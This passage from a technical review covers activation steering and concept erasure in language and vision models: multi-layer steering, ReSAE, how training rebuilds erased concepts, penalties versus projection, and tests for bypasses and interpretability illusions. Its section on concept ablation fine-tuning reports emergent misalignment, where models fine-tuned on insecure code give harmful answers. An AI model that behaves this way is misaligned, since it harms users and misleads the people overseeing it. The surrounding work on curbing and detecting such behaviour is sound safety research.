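In Llama, editing one layer did as well as the full method on toxicity and clearly better on sycophancy. This would be surprising if the residual stream normally returned to what it would have been without the edit. The Llama toxicity figures are hard to interpret, though, because a perplexity ratio of 0.12 suggests that the text had become very repetitive. Gemma's sycophancy result is the best evidence for combining several aligned layers.

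Another experiment increased the number of edited layers in Gemma from one to four, and the reduction in toxicity rose from 4.0 to 8.6 points. But the edit strength at each layer stayed the same, so the total strength rose as well. The result would look much the same if the activations never returned toward their original values after an edit and the effects of the four edits added up.

The claim that CircuitSteer is easier to tune has better support. Ordinary difference-of-means vectors at the same four layers of Gemma reduced toxicity by up to 23.2 points, compared with 11.3 for CircuitSteer, but they kept perplexity within the accepted range at only two of seven strengths. CircuitSteer did so at all seven. Part of this advantage could come from vector length, because the same coefficient can produce edits of different sizes with the two methods.

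A direct test would subtract the unedited stream from the edited one at every later layer, once after a single edit and once after several edits with the same total dose. If the mechanism is right, the difference should shrink after the single edit and persist with the repeated ones. Sinii and colleagues measured the difference after a single edit with their own steering vectors and found that it still shared a direction across tokens at every later layer. But they used cosine similarity, which ignores length, so the difference could still have shrunk.

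### Several layers for each input

The best combination of layers can also depend on the prompt. Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, tried all 4,960 possible sets of three layers for each input in two models, Llama 3 8B and Aya Expanse 8B. The inputs were yes/no questions about six personality traits. Taking the three layers with the largest individual effects achieved 93% to 100% of the best possible gain in Llama and 68% to 98% in Aya, depending on the trait. These figures exclude inputs where the model was already almost certain of the intended answer.

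The simple ranking works because neighbouring layers can largely substitute for one another. The steering vectors at layers 13 to 19 had an average cosine similarity of 0.65 in Llama and 0.61 in Aya. The best set also often included a layer that had almost no effect. In Llama, a third of the best sets contained one of the first three layers, and adding a third layer to such a set gained only 0.02 points, compared with 8 points for a useful third layer. For many inputs, then, the best choice was effectively one or two layers.

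Both searches require the intended answer. W2S-Multi, which did well in the earlier comparison with TopoSteer, doesn't require it during use. It trains one small model to rank the layers from the prompt and another to predict which answer steering should favour. It can then add up to five layers, one at a time, checking each step with a short steered run and stopping when the gain levels off. On average it chose 2.6 layers in Llama and 1.8 in Aya. When the number was fixed at three, the layers chosen by the ranking achieved an average of 93% of the best possible gain in Llama and 65% in Aya.

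The main danger of adding layers was a loss of fluency. Nelwan and Wicaksono had the models explain their answers and counted an explanation as a severe failure if steering raised its perplexity by more than 100. Of the 942 severe failures, 915 occurred in Llama for one trait, the desire to create allies. Of those, 30 occurred with three layers, 261 with four and 624 with five. Adding layers can ruin the text, but these numbers don't give a safe limit for other models or traits.

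Steering at several layers also reduced accuracy when the same layers were edited for every input. Out of 2,400 answers, steering at one layer chosen for its high average effect corrected 140 wrong answers and spoiled 12 right ones. Steering at five such layers corrected 228 and spoiled 249.

The effect of steering more layers is easy to confuse with the effect of a larger total dose. Steering all 32 layers of Llama at full strength lowered the probability of the intended answer by 12 to 32 points, depending on the trait, and often destroyed the text. Dividing each vector by √32, or about 5.7, raised the probability by 8 to 12 points instead. The number of layers was the same, so the excessive dose must have caused most of the damage.

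Nelwan and Wicaksono give two explanations for the loss of fluency that seem to conflict. One is the direction of the edits, since the final stream did not get longer, and the other is the edits' accumulated size. Both can be true, because a larger total edit can turn the stream towards the steering vector without lengthening it, and normalization keeps only the direction. But the experiment with the smaller total edit contradicts their broader claim that direction matters more than strength.

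For the fragile trait in Llama, stopping early cut the average rise in perplexity from 45 to 20 but also reduced the gain from 15.9 to 10.6 points.

### Correcting later edits for earlier ones

An edit that replaces the state has a related problem, because an earlier edit changes the input to the later one. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) studied this by replacing the states at several layers with reconstructions from sparse autoencoders. An ordinary autoencoder is trained on states from the unedited model, so if an edit at layer 6 shifts the state at layer 12, the autoencoder there receives an input unlike its training data.

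ReSAE first fits a linear prediction of each edited layer's state from the previous edited layer's state, and trains the autoencoder only on what the prediction misses. During a run, it computes

remainder = current state − (A · previous reconstruction + c)

and adds the prediction back after reconstructing the remainder. The matrix A and vector c come from unedited runs.

Suppose the states are single numbers, with A = 1 and c = 0. In the unedited model, the earlier state is 10 and the later one is 13, so the remainder is 3. An edit lowers the earlier state to 8, and the later one falls to 11. An ordinary autoencoder would receive 11 instead of 13. ReSAE subtracts 8, so its autoencoder still receives 3, and the reconstructed state is 8 + 3 = 11. This correction keeps the second edit from distorting the effect of the first. It is exact only if the first edit changes the later state by the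 amount the linear prediction gives.

In Gemma 2 9B, replacing the states at four to seven layers raised the prediction loss by 1.59 to 2.37 with ordinary autoencoders and by 0.74 to 1.09 with ReSAE. In Pythia 1.4B, ReSAE did better when the autoencoders could use 160 or 320 features per token, but worse when they could use only a few.

Poduval and colleagues also measured how far the combined effect of several replacements differs from the sum of their separate effects:

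overinteraction = joint increase in loss − sum of the separate increases

If two replacements raise the loss by 0.3 and 0.4 separately but by 0.5 together, the overinteraction is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2. A value near zero makes the combined effect easier to predict, though not necessarily smaller. In Pythia, ReSAE's overinteraction was much closer to zero than that of ordinary autoencoders when ReSAE could use at least 80 features.

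ReSAE did not help with removal. One test deleted features tied to a misleading attribute while trying to keep the information needed for a task. ReSAE scored lower than ordinary autoencoders on this test in all eight comparisons on Pythia. Subtracting the predictable part may make a state easier to reconstruct without making a concept easier to isolate.

### One layer or several

Editing several layers to remove a concept is worth considering if the first edit leaves a trace of it, as linear erasure usually does. Concept scrubbing is the natural choice if the concept must stay linearly unreadable throughout the rest of the network. The Pythia results show how much scrubbing can damage the model, so it makes sense to compare it with a single edit first.

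Steering doesn't require the same coverage. It is sensible to start with one well-chosen layer and add a second only if it improves the result on new prompts at the same total dose. The Llama results for CircuitSteer show that one layer can be better, while the per-input experiments show that two or three can help.

Editing several layers also makes it harder to tell which edit caused the result. Suppose editing either layer 10 or layer 20 alone raises a score by 6 points, but editing both raises it by only 8. Whichever edit the researcher makes second appears to add only 2 points. The Shapley value averages each edit's contribution over both orders. It credits each edit with 4 points but doesn't show how the edits interact. Testing every combination of edits at five layers takes 32 conditions, including the one with no edits.

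Concept scrubbing raised the loss of LLaMA 7B by 1.04 bits, but that figure also doesn't show which layers relied on the part-of-speech information. *LEACE* reports edits to one layer at a time in BERT, where editing layer 11 reduced accuracy the most.

Repeated replacement can guarantee the result in advance. In one intervention, Shih and colleagues replace the last token's state with its value from a correct prompt at a chosen block and every later block. If the final replacement comes after the last block, the next-token probabilities must match those of the correct prompt, whatever the earlier replacements did.

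## When the network keeps training after the edit

All the guarantees so far assume that the weights are fixed. If the network continues training with an edit in place, the edited locations still form a cut, because training adds no connections. But the earlier blocks can learn to encode a removed concept along a direction that the projection does not remove.

### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Some researchers leave an edit in place during fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset) to control what the model learns. Fine-tuning can have odd side effects. When Betley and colleagues trained language models to write code with security holes, the models also began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment.

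Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues developed in 2025, can be used to prevent this side effect. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) summarize the design in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. Casademunt's team finds directions for unwanted concepts with sparse autoencoders or principal component analysis, which picks out the directions of greatest variation. They project these directions out of the activations throughout fine-tuning, then switch the projection off and test the ordinary model. With directions from principal component analysis, this cut emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. In Mistral Small 24B, the reduction was about sixfold.

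Suppose a model's output initially gives a direction v a weight of 0, and ordinary fine-tuning would raise this weight to 3. If the researcher projects v out during fine-tuning, changing the weight has no effect on the output, so the weight receives no gradient and is still 0 when the researcher switches the projection off. However, a weight that started at 3 would also still be 3. The method can therefore stop a model from learning to use a concept, but it doesn't remove a use the model had already learned.

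It also protects only the directions it projects out. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned a model on insecure code while projecting out a single direction, the average difference between its misaligned and aligned answers. This lowered the share of misaligned answers from 4.75% to 1.6%, and the model kept its coding skill. Projecting out a random direction left the share at 4.4%, so the chosen direction clearly mattered. But about a third of the misalignment remained, and the model may have learned that part along other directions.

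Adding a vector during training is riskier. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned a model on bad medical advice while steering it away from the misaligned direction. Misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%, but steering along random directions caused no increase. One possible reason is that the network can learn to offset the addition. If an edit subtracts 3 along v on every input, the network can learn to add 3, which leaves 3 too much along v when the researcher switches the edit off. Drake and Eberstadt instead argue that the direction is only one part of how the model fits openly harmful data, so pushing against it doesn't prevent the misalignment.

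### How training rebuilds a concept

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happens below a projection. It starts with two linear layers. The input consists of useful features x and an unwanted feature c. The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix W to produce a vector z. A fixed projection P removes the direction that holds c, and the head computes the output w · Pz.

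Let δ be the prediction minus the target, E an average over examples and η the learning rate. With squared loss, one training step changes W_c, the column of W that writes c, by

change in W_c = −η · Pw · E[δc]

Pw, the part of the head that remains after the projection, can't be close to zero because the head uses it to read the useful features. E[δc] is zero in a well-trained network, but removing c makes the error δ depend on c. Both factors are therefore large from the first training step after the edit, even if the projection was perfect.

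Take one useful feature x, and let x and c be independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The target is x + 2c, the first layer outputs z = (x, c), and the head is w = (1, 2). Projecting out the second coordinate leaves an output of x, so the error is −2c and E[δc] = −2. With η = 0.1,

change in W_c = −0.1 · (1, 0) · (−2) = (0.2, 0)

The first coordinate is now x + 0.2c, and so is the output. A single step has restored a tenth of the lost dependence on c, through a coordinate that the projection doesn't touch. The old copy in the second coordinate hasn't changed, because no gradient reaches it.

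The new copy also shares the first coordinate with x. If the researcher projects out that coordinate too, this removes both c and x.

Deeper networks have more places to rebuild the concept. Put the projection after block j of a residual network and write F for everything above it, so that the output is F(Pr_j). For block i, at or below the projection, with weights θ_i, a training step is

change in θ_i = −η · E[δ · (∂f_i/∂θ_i)ᵀ · (∂r_j/∂r_i)ᵀ · P∇F]

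From right to left, ∇F is the direction in which the output is most sensitive to the stream, and P deletes its erased part. The next factor carries the signal down to block i, and the one after it converts the signal into changes to that block's weights. The factor that carries the signal down is

∂r_j/∂r_i = (I + ∂f_j/∂r_(j−1)) · … · (I + ∂f_(i+1)/∂r_i)

Multiplying this out gives a sum in which one term is I, the contribution of the skip connections. Through that term, every block below the edit, however far down, receives P∇F at full strength. The skip connections that carry information around an edited block therefore also carry the training signal to rebuild what a later edit removed.

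Now suppose that block i ends by multiplying some internal values g_i by an output matrix, as attention and MLP sublayers do. If w stands for a linear approximation of everything above the edit, the skip connections alone change that matrix by

−η · Pw · E[δg_i]ᵀ

This has the same form as the two-layer formula, with g_i in place of c. So any block whose internal values correlate with the concept learns to write it along Pw.

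Only the part of block j's output matrix that writes in the erased directions is exactly frozen. Its output goes straight into the projection, so it can't affect the loss. The rest of block j keeps training, so the amount the block writes in those directions can still change. Earlier blocks are less constrained, because another block below the edit may read what they write in an erased direction and copy it to a direction the projection doesn't remove. The derivation applies to networks that add each block's output directly to the residual stream, as most current transformers do.

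Stopping training early can preserve some of the projection's effect if concept c overlaps with the useful features. In the linear model, part of the lost accuracy comes back quickly through those features, and the network's reliance on c recovers fully only later. In an example from Fel and colleagues, c has a correlation of 0.95 with a combination of the useful features. At the best stopping point, reliance on c is 53% of its original value, and only 2.1% of the extra loss from the projection remains. Without any correlation, reliance is already at 86% when the loss has recovered that far. Training to convergence brings reliance back to 100% in both cases, which is why Fel and colleagues think such edits suit short fine-tuning runs better than long pretraining.

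### Refitting the projection

A natural response is to refit the projection regularly so that it follows the concept as training moves it. Fel and colleagues tested this on a small residual network with one ReLU block below the projection, one above it and a linear head. The network classified random inputs with six useful features and one unwanted feature. The best possible accuracy was 79.2% with the unwanted feature and 60.8% without it. After 10,000 ordinary training steps, they switched on the projection and trained for 6,000 more. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

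With a fixed projection, the network rebuilt the feature within 100 steps. By then, a linear probe placed after the projection could predict the feature perfectly, and accuracy had returned to about 79.2%.

In other runs, the projection was refitted every 20 steps. At first the network rebuilt a linear copy of the feature within each interval, and each refit removed it. Accuracy immediately after a refit was close to 60.8% for the first few hundred steps, so the network still depended on the linear copy. Between steps 600 and 800, accuracy after a refit rose to within a point of 79.2% in every run and stayed there. The network was using the feature in a nonlinear form that the projection didn't remove. Just before a refit, a linear probe explained only 12% to 27% of the feature's variance, while a small MLP explained 95% to 96%.

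The nonlinear copy was present before any further training. Right after the first projection, an MLP probe could explain 90% to 93% of the feature's variance. Training strengthened this copy and changed the block above so that it could read it. This took longer than rebuilding a linear copy because strengthening the nonlinear copy helps little until a later block can read it, and learning to read it helps little while the copy is weak.

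For comparison, Fel and colleagues removed the block above the projection, so that the linear head read the projected stream directly. They again refitted every 20 steps, but the network never recovered its use of the feature. Without the block, the output is a linear function of the stream, and after each refit no such function correlates with the feature, so the head couldn't use the nonlinear copy that survived.

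| Projection | What follows it | Accuracy late in training, right after a fresh projection |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | ReLU block and linear head | 57% to 60% |
| Refitted every 20 steps | ReLU block and linear head | 78.8% to 79.0% |
| Refitted every 20 steps | Linear head only | 50% to 51% |

It is hard to predict how frequent refits can be before the network learns a nonlinear copy of the feature. In a separate single run, where the best accuracy was 80.6% with the feature and 65.2% without it, the network learned the nonlinear form when refits were at most 10 steps apart and kept rebuilding linear copies when they were at least 20 steps apart. But in the five-seed experiment, the network ended with a nonlinear copy at an interval of 20 steps.

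All these results depend on projecting out the right direction. Fel and colleagues projected out the direction in which the stream varies together with the feature. When they instead projected out the direction of an ordinary least-squares probe, the projection did not remove the feature, so the network did not need to rebuild it. Accuracy stayed at 79%, and another linear probe could still recover the feature perfectly.

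### Birds and backgrounds

Fel and colleagues also studied a real image model, DINOv2, on Waterbirds, a task that involves telling landbirds from waterbirds. In their version, all 2,066 training images showed landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, so a model could classify every one correctly from the background alone. The test images showed both kinds of bird on both backgrounds. The main measure was worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. Ordinary training reached 51.6%.

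The AUROC measured how well a probe could still recognize the background. It is the probability that the probe gives a random water scene a higher score than a random land scene, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

In one experiment, LEACE was applied at block 9 and the whole model was allowed to train. Immediately after the edit, the original background direction had an AUROC of 0.44 and a newly fitted linear probe had 0.59, but a nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98. Within two layers, linear probes could detect the background again. The edit had made the mean activations for land and water equal, but the activations still spread around those means in different directions, and the following layers converted that difference into one that a linear probe could detect.

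When Fel and colleagues applied the erasure after the last layer instead, even a newly fitted nonlinear probe failed to recover the background. This fits the toy experiment, in which the nonlinear copy grew strong only when a later block could learn to read it. Fel and colleagues give the same explanation, describing the readout after the last layer as linear. But elsewhere they say that the fully trainable models had a three-layer readout with nonlinear functions, which could in principle learn to read such a copy. A linear readout may therefore not be the reason that erasing after the last layer worked better.

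The block 9 result also doesn't prove that training caused the leak, because later layers can decode a nonlinear trace in a frozen network too. The comparison would be more informative if it included measurements of the same layers with the weights fixed.

The stronger evidence for rebuilding in DINOv2 comes from an experiment without erasure. Fel and colleagues trained the model with a penalty for using the background along one fixed direction. In ordinary training, the average difference between land and water images barely moved, but with the penalty it moved away from that direction as the encoder shifted the background information to where the penalty didn't apply.

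### Erasing a concept or penalizing its use

The penalty in that experiment leaves the activations alone and changes what the network learns to do with them. Training minimizes

task loss + λ · E[ν²]

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and ν measures how much the output score s depends on the concept direction v. Fel and colleagues compared several versions of ν. Two of them, for an activation h, are

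Gradient: ν = ∇s · v

Gradient × Input: ν = (∇s · v)(h · v)

A third version, Shuffle, replaces the component of one image's activation along v with that of another image and measures how much the score changes. With a linear head, all these penalties are zero exactly when the head is orthogonal to v.

If the encoder stays frozen, penalties and erasure work about equally well. All seven penalties brought worst-group accuracy above 94%, and erasure by projection or LEACE gave comparable results. Differences appeared once the encoder could train. With the penalty at the last layer, worst-group accuracy was between 93% and 97.7%. With the penalty at block 9, it ranged from 85.9% for Gradient × Input to 93.8% for Shuffle, and the penalties did better than erasure.

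A penalty probably works better than erasure at an earlier layer because ν depends on the final score, which reflects everything later blocks do with v, whereas erasure controls only what the activation contains at the site. A penalty also doesn't remove information that the next blocks could learn to recover, although the task still rewards the network for finding another way to use the background.

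The penalized direction therefore needs refreshing too. In one experiment with Gradient × Input, refreshing the direction every 50 steps raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to about 95%, where it stayed. With 5,000 steps between refreshes, the model's use of the background increased again after each refresh.

The choice of penalty also affects whether the model keeps the information. Suppose ∇s · v = 2 and h · v = 3, so Gradient × Input gives 6. Training can bring this product to zero by making the score insensitive to v, which reduces ∇s · v, or by making the encoder stop writing v, which reduces h · v. In DINOv2, the encoder stopped writing a good deal of v, and the AUROC of newly fitted probes, both linear and nonlinear, fell from 0.98 to 0.84. With the plain Gradient penalty, the background stayed readable. A developer who wants the model to keep the information but not use it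 can block the gradient through h · v.

Penalties require training, so they cannot be used on a model whose weights must stay fixed, and the gradient-based ones normally need a second backward pass at each step. The information may also remain in the activations, where anyone with access can read it. A penalty suits a bird classifier that should ignore backgrounds, but it would not be enough for a developer who has to remove personal data from the activations.

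Adversarial training is an older way to push information out of the activations. In *Deep Concept Removal*, Klochkov, Ton and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes at several layers to detect a concept while training the network to make the probes fail. Earlier experiments in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) had found that adversarial training failed to remove a concept completely and could even make a classifier start using a concept it had previously ignored.

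According to the same study, a probe's accuracy can stay above chance even after a successful removal. If the bird and the background are correlated, as with gender and profession, the bird alone gives some information about the background.

### The cost of editing at the last layer

The linear-head experiment is a weak argument for editing just before the output head. The nonlinear copy was useless there, but the network also ended up at 50% to 51% accuracy, no better than guessing. A network that had never seen the unwanted feature could have reached 60.8%.

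Each new linear copy grew along Pw, the direction through which the head read the useful features, so each refit erased part of those features along with the copy. After about 600 steps, the refits had made the output nearly the same for every input.

Something similar may happen to a lesser extent in real models. When LEACE was applied at the last layer of DINOv2 and refitted at every step, the cosine similarity between the background direction and the direction separating the two kinds of bird rose from 0.04 to 0.39. In ResNet-50, a convolutional network, it rose from 0.14 to 0.44. At a similarity of 0.39, projecting out the background direction would also remove about 15% of the squared length of the difference between the two kinds of bird.

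A linear head doesn't help unless the developer keeps refitting the projection. In the two-layer model, a linear head directly follows a fixed projection, but the network still returns to its full use of the unwanted feature because the new copy is linear and the head can read it. Editing at the last layer therefore protects only against nonlinear copies, and a developer who wants to stop linear ones during training has to accept the risk from refitting.

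The toy results suggest that a developer who only needs the concept gone from the finished model could do less work by training first, then fitting the projection once and freezing the weights. In the runs with a fixed projection, the useful and unwanted features slowly moved apart again after the initial rebuild. A new projection fitted in the first 1,000 steps cut accuracy to 42–56%, while one fitted in the last 2,000 steps left it at 57–60%, close to the 60.8% possible without the feature. The block above also had not learned to use the nonlinear copy, because a linear one had been available throughout. Nobody has shown that this works in large models, and any further training would start the rebuilding again.

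If training must continue after the edit, freezing every block below it prevents those blocks from encoding the concept in a new form. The layers above can still learn to use any trace of the concept that the edit left, so freezing the lower blocks works best with an edit that removes nonlinear traces as well as linear ones.

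## Testing whether anything gets around the edit

Once the weights are fixed, a researcher can test the edit and rely on the result. It is best to check first whether any path avoids the edited sites, because if one does, a probe at those sites may find no trace of the concept while the output still depends on it. The researcher can then check what the edit leaves behind, and finally how the network behaves.

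### Copying the whole state

A researcher can test the sites without the planned edit by running the network on an input B, saving the complete state at those sites, and copying it into a run on another input, A, of the same length. If the sites form a cut, the output must equal B's up to rounding. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove this for the stream at all positions of one layer and for the final state just before the output head. Any larger difference means that something from A still reaches the output. If the output equals A's instead, the replacement never took effect, perhaps because the code changed a temporary copy of the activation.

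The earlier network with a single-number stream shows how the test works. In the version that also adds r0 to the output, an input of 1 gives 7 and an input of 2 gives 14. Copying r1 = 6 from the second run into the first gives 12 + 1 = 13. The output is 1 too low because the extra connection still carries the old input. Copying that connection's value as well gives 14.

To locate a bypass in a larger network, the researcher adds candidate sites to the edit one at a time and repeats the test after each addition. Candidates include other token positions, long skip connections and parallel streams. There may be several bypasses, so each added site stays in until the outputs match. The researcher then removes sites one by one to see which ones are necessary for the cut.

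The size of the remaining difference is a poor guide during this search. Tanyel and Ayvaz used pairs of film reviews that differed in two words, and measured how far copying states moved the model from a positive to a negative completion. At layer 2 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the state at either word alone moved the score about half as far as copying the whole layer. In Pythia-410M, copying the states at both words moved the score further than changing the whole input did, by 20.3% at layer 14 and 21.7% at layer 15. An incomplete set of sites can therefore overshoot, and could match B on a single score by coincidence. Comparing all the logits on many pairs of inputs avoids this.

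Inputs A and B need the same length, aligned tokens and the same padding, because attention uses position numbers and the attention mask directly. The test therefore can't detect a bypass that carries only the prompt's length. A and B should also differ at as many positions as possible. If they share their first ten tokens, a bypass through those tokens carries the same values in both runs, so the test can't detect it.

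Some mismatches come from the code. Copying B's state into B's own run should change nothing, so any difference shows how much rounding to allow for. Tanyel and Ayvaz kept this difference small by using 32-bit numbers and deterministic computation. They also point out that the last hidden state saved by the Hugging Face library already includes the final normalization, so copying it into the output of the last block would normalize it twice.

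During text generation, the researcher needs to replace the state at every new token. Suppose the site is the stream entering block 10, and the researcher copies B's state only while the network processes the prompt. The first prediction matches B's, but the second can differ because blocks 1 to 9 still use A's cached keys and values. If the researcher also copies B's state at each new token and feeds both runs the same generated tokens, the logits should match at every step. If they don't, repeating the test without the cache shows whether old cache entries caused the mismatch.

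### Training new probes

A match shows that nothing bypasses the sites, but the edit may still leave the concept in the state that passes through them. To check this, the researcher applies the edit and trains new linear and nonlinear probes on the edited activations at the sites and at later layers. The probes should predict the concept no better than a constant guess. If the concept correlates with information that the edit is meant to keep, the probes should do no better than a prediction from that information alone.

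If a nonlinear probe can recover the concept at the edited site but a linear probe can't, the edit has left information about the concept in nonlinear form. Probes can also fail at the site and succeed a few layers later. If every path from the input to those layers passes through the site and the concept has no other source, the later layers must have computed the concept from information in the edited state that the probes at the site did not detect.

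A probe's failure after the edit is informative only if the same kind of probe, trained on the same amount of data, succeeds before the edit. The probe also has to take all the edited positions as input together. Suppose one token holds a random bit, and another holds the same bit if the concept is absent and the opposite bit if it is present. Comparing the two tokens always reveals whether the concept is present, even though neither token gives any information about it alone.

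Trained models can similarly spread information across attention heads. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, looked in GPT-2 for the information about which of two names comes first in a sentence. They trained a direction, replaced the activation's component along it with the one from another prompt, and counted how often the answer changed as intended. This worked about 48% of the time on the combined attention output of layer 8, less than 20% of the time on the two most important heads together, and never on any single head of that layer.

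A concept that probes can't find may still affect the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite a study that found the opposite case, in which a linear probe could read the moral framing of a question from a model's activations but the framing had no measurable effect on the model's verdicts. If the researcher wants the information gone, the edit has failed when a probe can still read the concept. If the model only has to stop using the information, its behaviour is the better test.

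### Performance without the concept

A drop in performance after an edit means little without knowing how large the drop should be. If X is everything the network may still use and y is the right answer, the best possible accuracy without the concept is

best accuracy = E[max over y of P(y | X)]

Suppose a language model assigns parcels to four equally common price codes, one for each combination of weight (light or heavy) and destination (home or abroad). Someone who knows only the weight has two codes to choose from and will be right half the time. If the model is still 70% accurate after an edit meant to remove information about the destination, some of that information is getting around the edit. If accuracy falls to 30%, the edit has also damaged the information about weight.

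An accuracy of exactly 50% isn't proof that the edit worked, because a model that retains the destination but has lost the weight would also score 50%. The researcher can tell the two cases apart by checking whether the wrong answers still have the right weight.

With real data, one can estimate the limit by training a comparison model on inputs that lack the concept, but the estimate will be too low if that model is weak. Fel and colleagues knew the exact limit for their toy network, so they could distinguish a rebuilt copy of the feature from damage to the other features.

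### Strength and random directions

The last check varies the strength of the edit. At zero strength, the output must match the unedited network's, which is a quick way to catch errors in the code. As the strength rises, the effect should build gradually. If it appears only when the activations are far outside their natural range, the edit may have disrupted the network in general. Counterweights also respond in the regular way described earlier only when the activations are within their natural range.

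The researcher then repeats the edit with random directions. If the edit adds a vector, the random vectors need to be the same length as the original. If the edit is a projection, matching the length of the change on each input is fairer than matching the number of directions removed. If the real direction and 99 random ones were equally effective, the real one would rank first only 1 time in 100.

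Comparing the edit with edits along random directions rules out general damage, but little else. In a space with 768 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any given one is typically about 0.04. A direction trained for its effect will easily have a larger effect than random ones, even if it works in a way that the network never uses by itself.

### States the network never produces

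Many edits put the network into a state that no input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, found this with three common methods: adding a difference of means, substituting a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping a learned subspace between inputs. In each case, the edited activations differed more from natural activations than natural activations differed from one another.

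An edit can produce a state that never occurs naturally, even if each number in that state is ordinary. Suppose the natural states fill a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the centre.

Grant and colleagues built a small example in which such a state misleads the researcher. The network has four activations and three hidden units:

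u_1 = max(0, 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 − 0.5)

u_2 = max(0, h_2 − 0.5)

u_3 = max(0, h_1 + h_2 − h_3 − h_4)

The network answers class A when the sum of the units is positive. The natural states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. Unit 3 outputs zero for all four. Adding the difference between the class means, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). This switches the answer to A, as intended, but only because unit 3 rises to 0.5, so the result doesn't show how the network normally recognizes class A.

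The side effects may stay hidden until the context changes. In an extended version, another number from the context can push the answer towards a third class, C. The edited network answers C once this number exceeds 0.75, whereas the unedited network does so only above 1.25. Tests that use only numbers up to 0.75 would not reveal this side effect.

To catch such cases, a researcher can list the units that are active in edited runs but never in natural ones, and repeat the edit in many contexts. Grant and colleagues also suggest moving the edited state to the nearest mixture of natural states of the target class. In the example, this moves the state to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the network no longer answers A. They take this as confirmation that the unnatural state caused the effect. But the network never produces this mixture either, and the correction also cancels the edit to the second B state,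 although that edit worked through unit 1, one of the units that normally signal class A. The list of newly active units is therefore the more reliable check here.

An unnatural state isn't always a problem, because the directions in which it is unusual may not affect the output of later layers. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support. They also trained subspace swaps to stay closer to natural states. On a synthetic task, their measure of the distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while success rates stayed above 99%. Swaps that stayed closer also transferred better to new classes, although the researchers showed this only on synthetic tasks.

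### Patches that work through a dormant pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a related false positive, in which copying the activation along one direction gives the right answer through a route that is normally inactive. In the paper's toy network, an input x produces the state (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second coordinate plus the third. The output is therefore x, and it comes entirely from the third coordinate. The first coordinate varies with x but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant because it is always zero, although changing it would change the output.

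Copying the activation along (1, 1, 0) from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as for x = 5, even though the third coordinate is still 1. The difference between the two runs in the first coordinate has changed the second coordinate from 0 to 2.

Projecting out the same direction would also make it look as if x had been removed when it had not. The projection turns (x, 0, x) into (x/2, −x/2, x), so the output is −x + x = 0 for every input, but x can still be read from any of the three coordinates. A probe would detect this, which is one reason to train probes even when the behavioural result looks perfect.

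In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov and colleagues reported a real case in GPT-2 small, on the task of working out who receives a gift. They trained a direction in the hidden activations of one MLP layer. Copying the activation along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but copying all of the layer's activations increased the preference by 8%. They found that the effect was slightly stronger with 100-dimensional subspaces.

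Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion", partly because they argue that the test Makelov and colleagues used can reject a correct direction. The test splits a direction into a part that the next weights map to zero and a part that affects their output. If the second part alone has a much smaller effect than the whole direction, the test indicates an illusion. Wu and colleagues applied the test to (0, 0, 1), the direction that the toy network really uses. Copying along the whole direction gives 5, but copying along only the second part gives 1.8, so the test wrongly indicates an illusion.

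The calculation is right, and (1, 1, 0) does better on this test, with 2.6. Wu and colleagues add that rescaling the shortened part to length one would make the problem worse. In fact, it would give 5 for both directions, so the test would flag neither. With or without rescaling, the test can't separate the two directions in this example, which is a weakness of the test. The dormant route still exists, because copying along (1, 1, 0), unlike copying along (0, 0, 1), doesn't change the coordinate that normally carries x.

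Wu and colleagues' objections to the evidence are stronger. Although the MLP direction reduced the preference by 46.7%, it changed the answer as intended in only 4.2% of cases. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model loses about half its preference but still gives the same answer. In a second experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on that same pair, so the training may have found a direction that only produces one answer. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case as interesting evidence about the network's hidden structure.

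Tanyel and Ayvaz propose measuring the disagreement without settling the terminology. They compare the effect of a learned direction with the effect of copying the whole state at the same site. Copying involves no training and transfers only what the network computed there. In six small language models, the learned direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At one word of a film review, copying the whole state produced 9% of the effect of changing the entire input, while the learned direction produced 86%. Most of the difference disappeared when they held the attention weights fixed.

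Copying part of a state can raise the score more than copying all of it, because the rest of the state can lower the score. Suppose the change between two inputs is (1, 0) and the score increases equally with both coordinates. Copying the whole state raises the score by 1. Copying only along the direction halfway in angle between (1, 0) and (1, 1) raises it by 1.21, because this leaves out a perpendicular part that would lower the score by 0.21. Training that rewards a larger effect finds such directions. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of copying the whole state, most of the excess effect disappeared.

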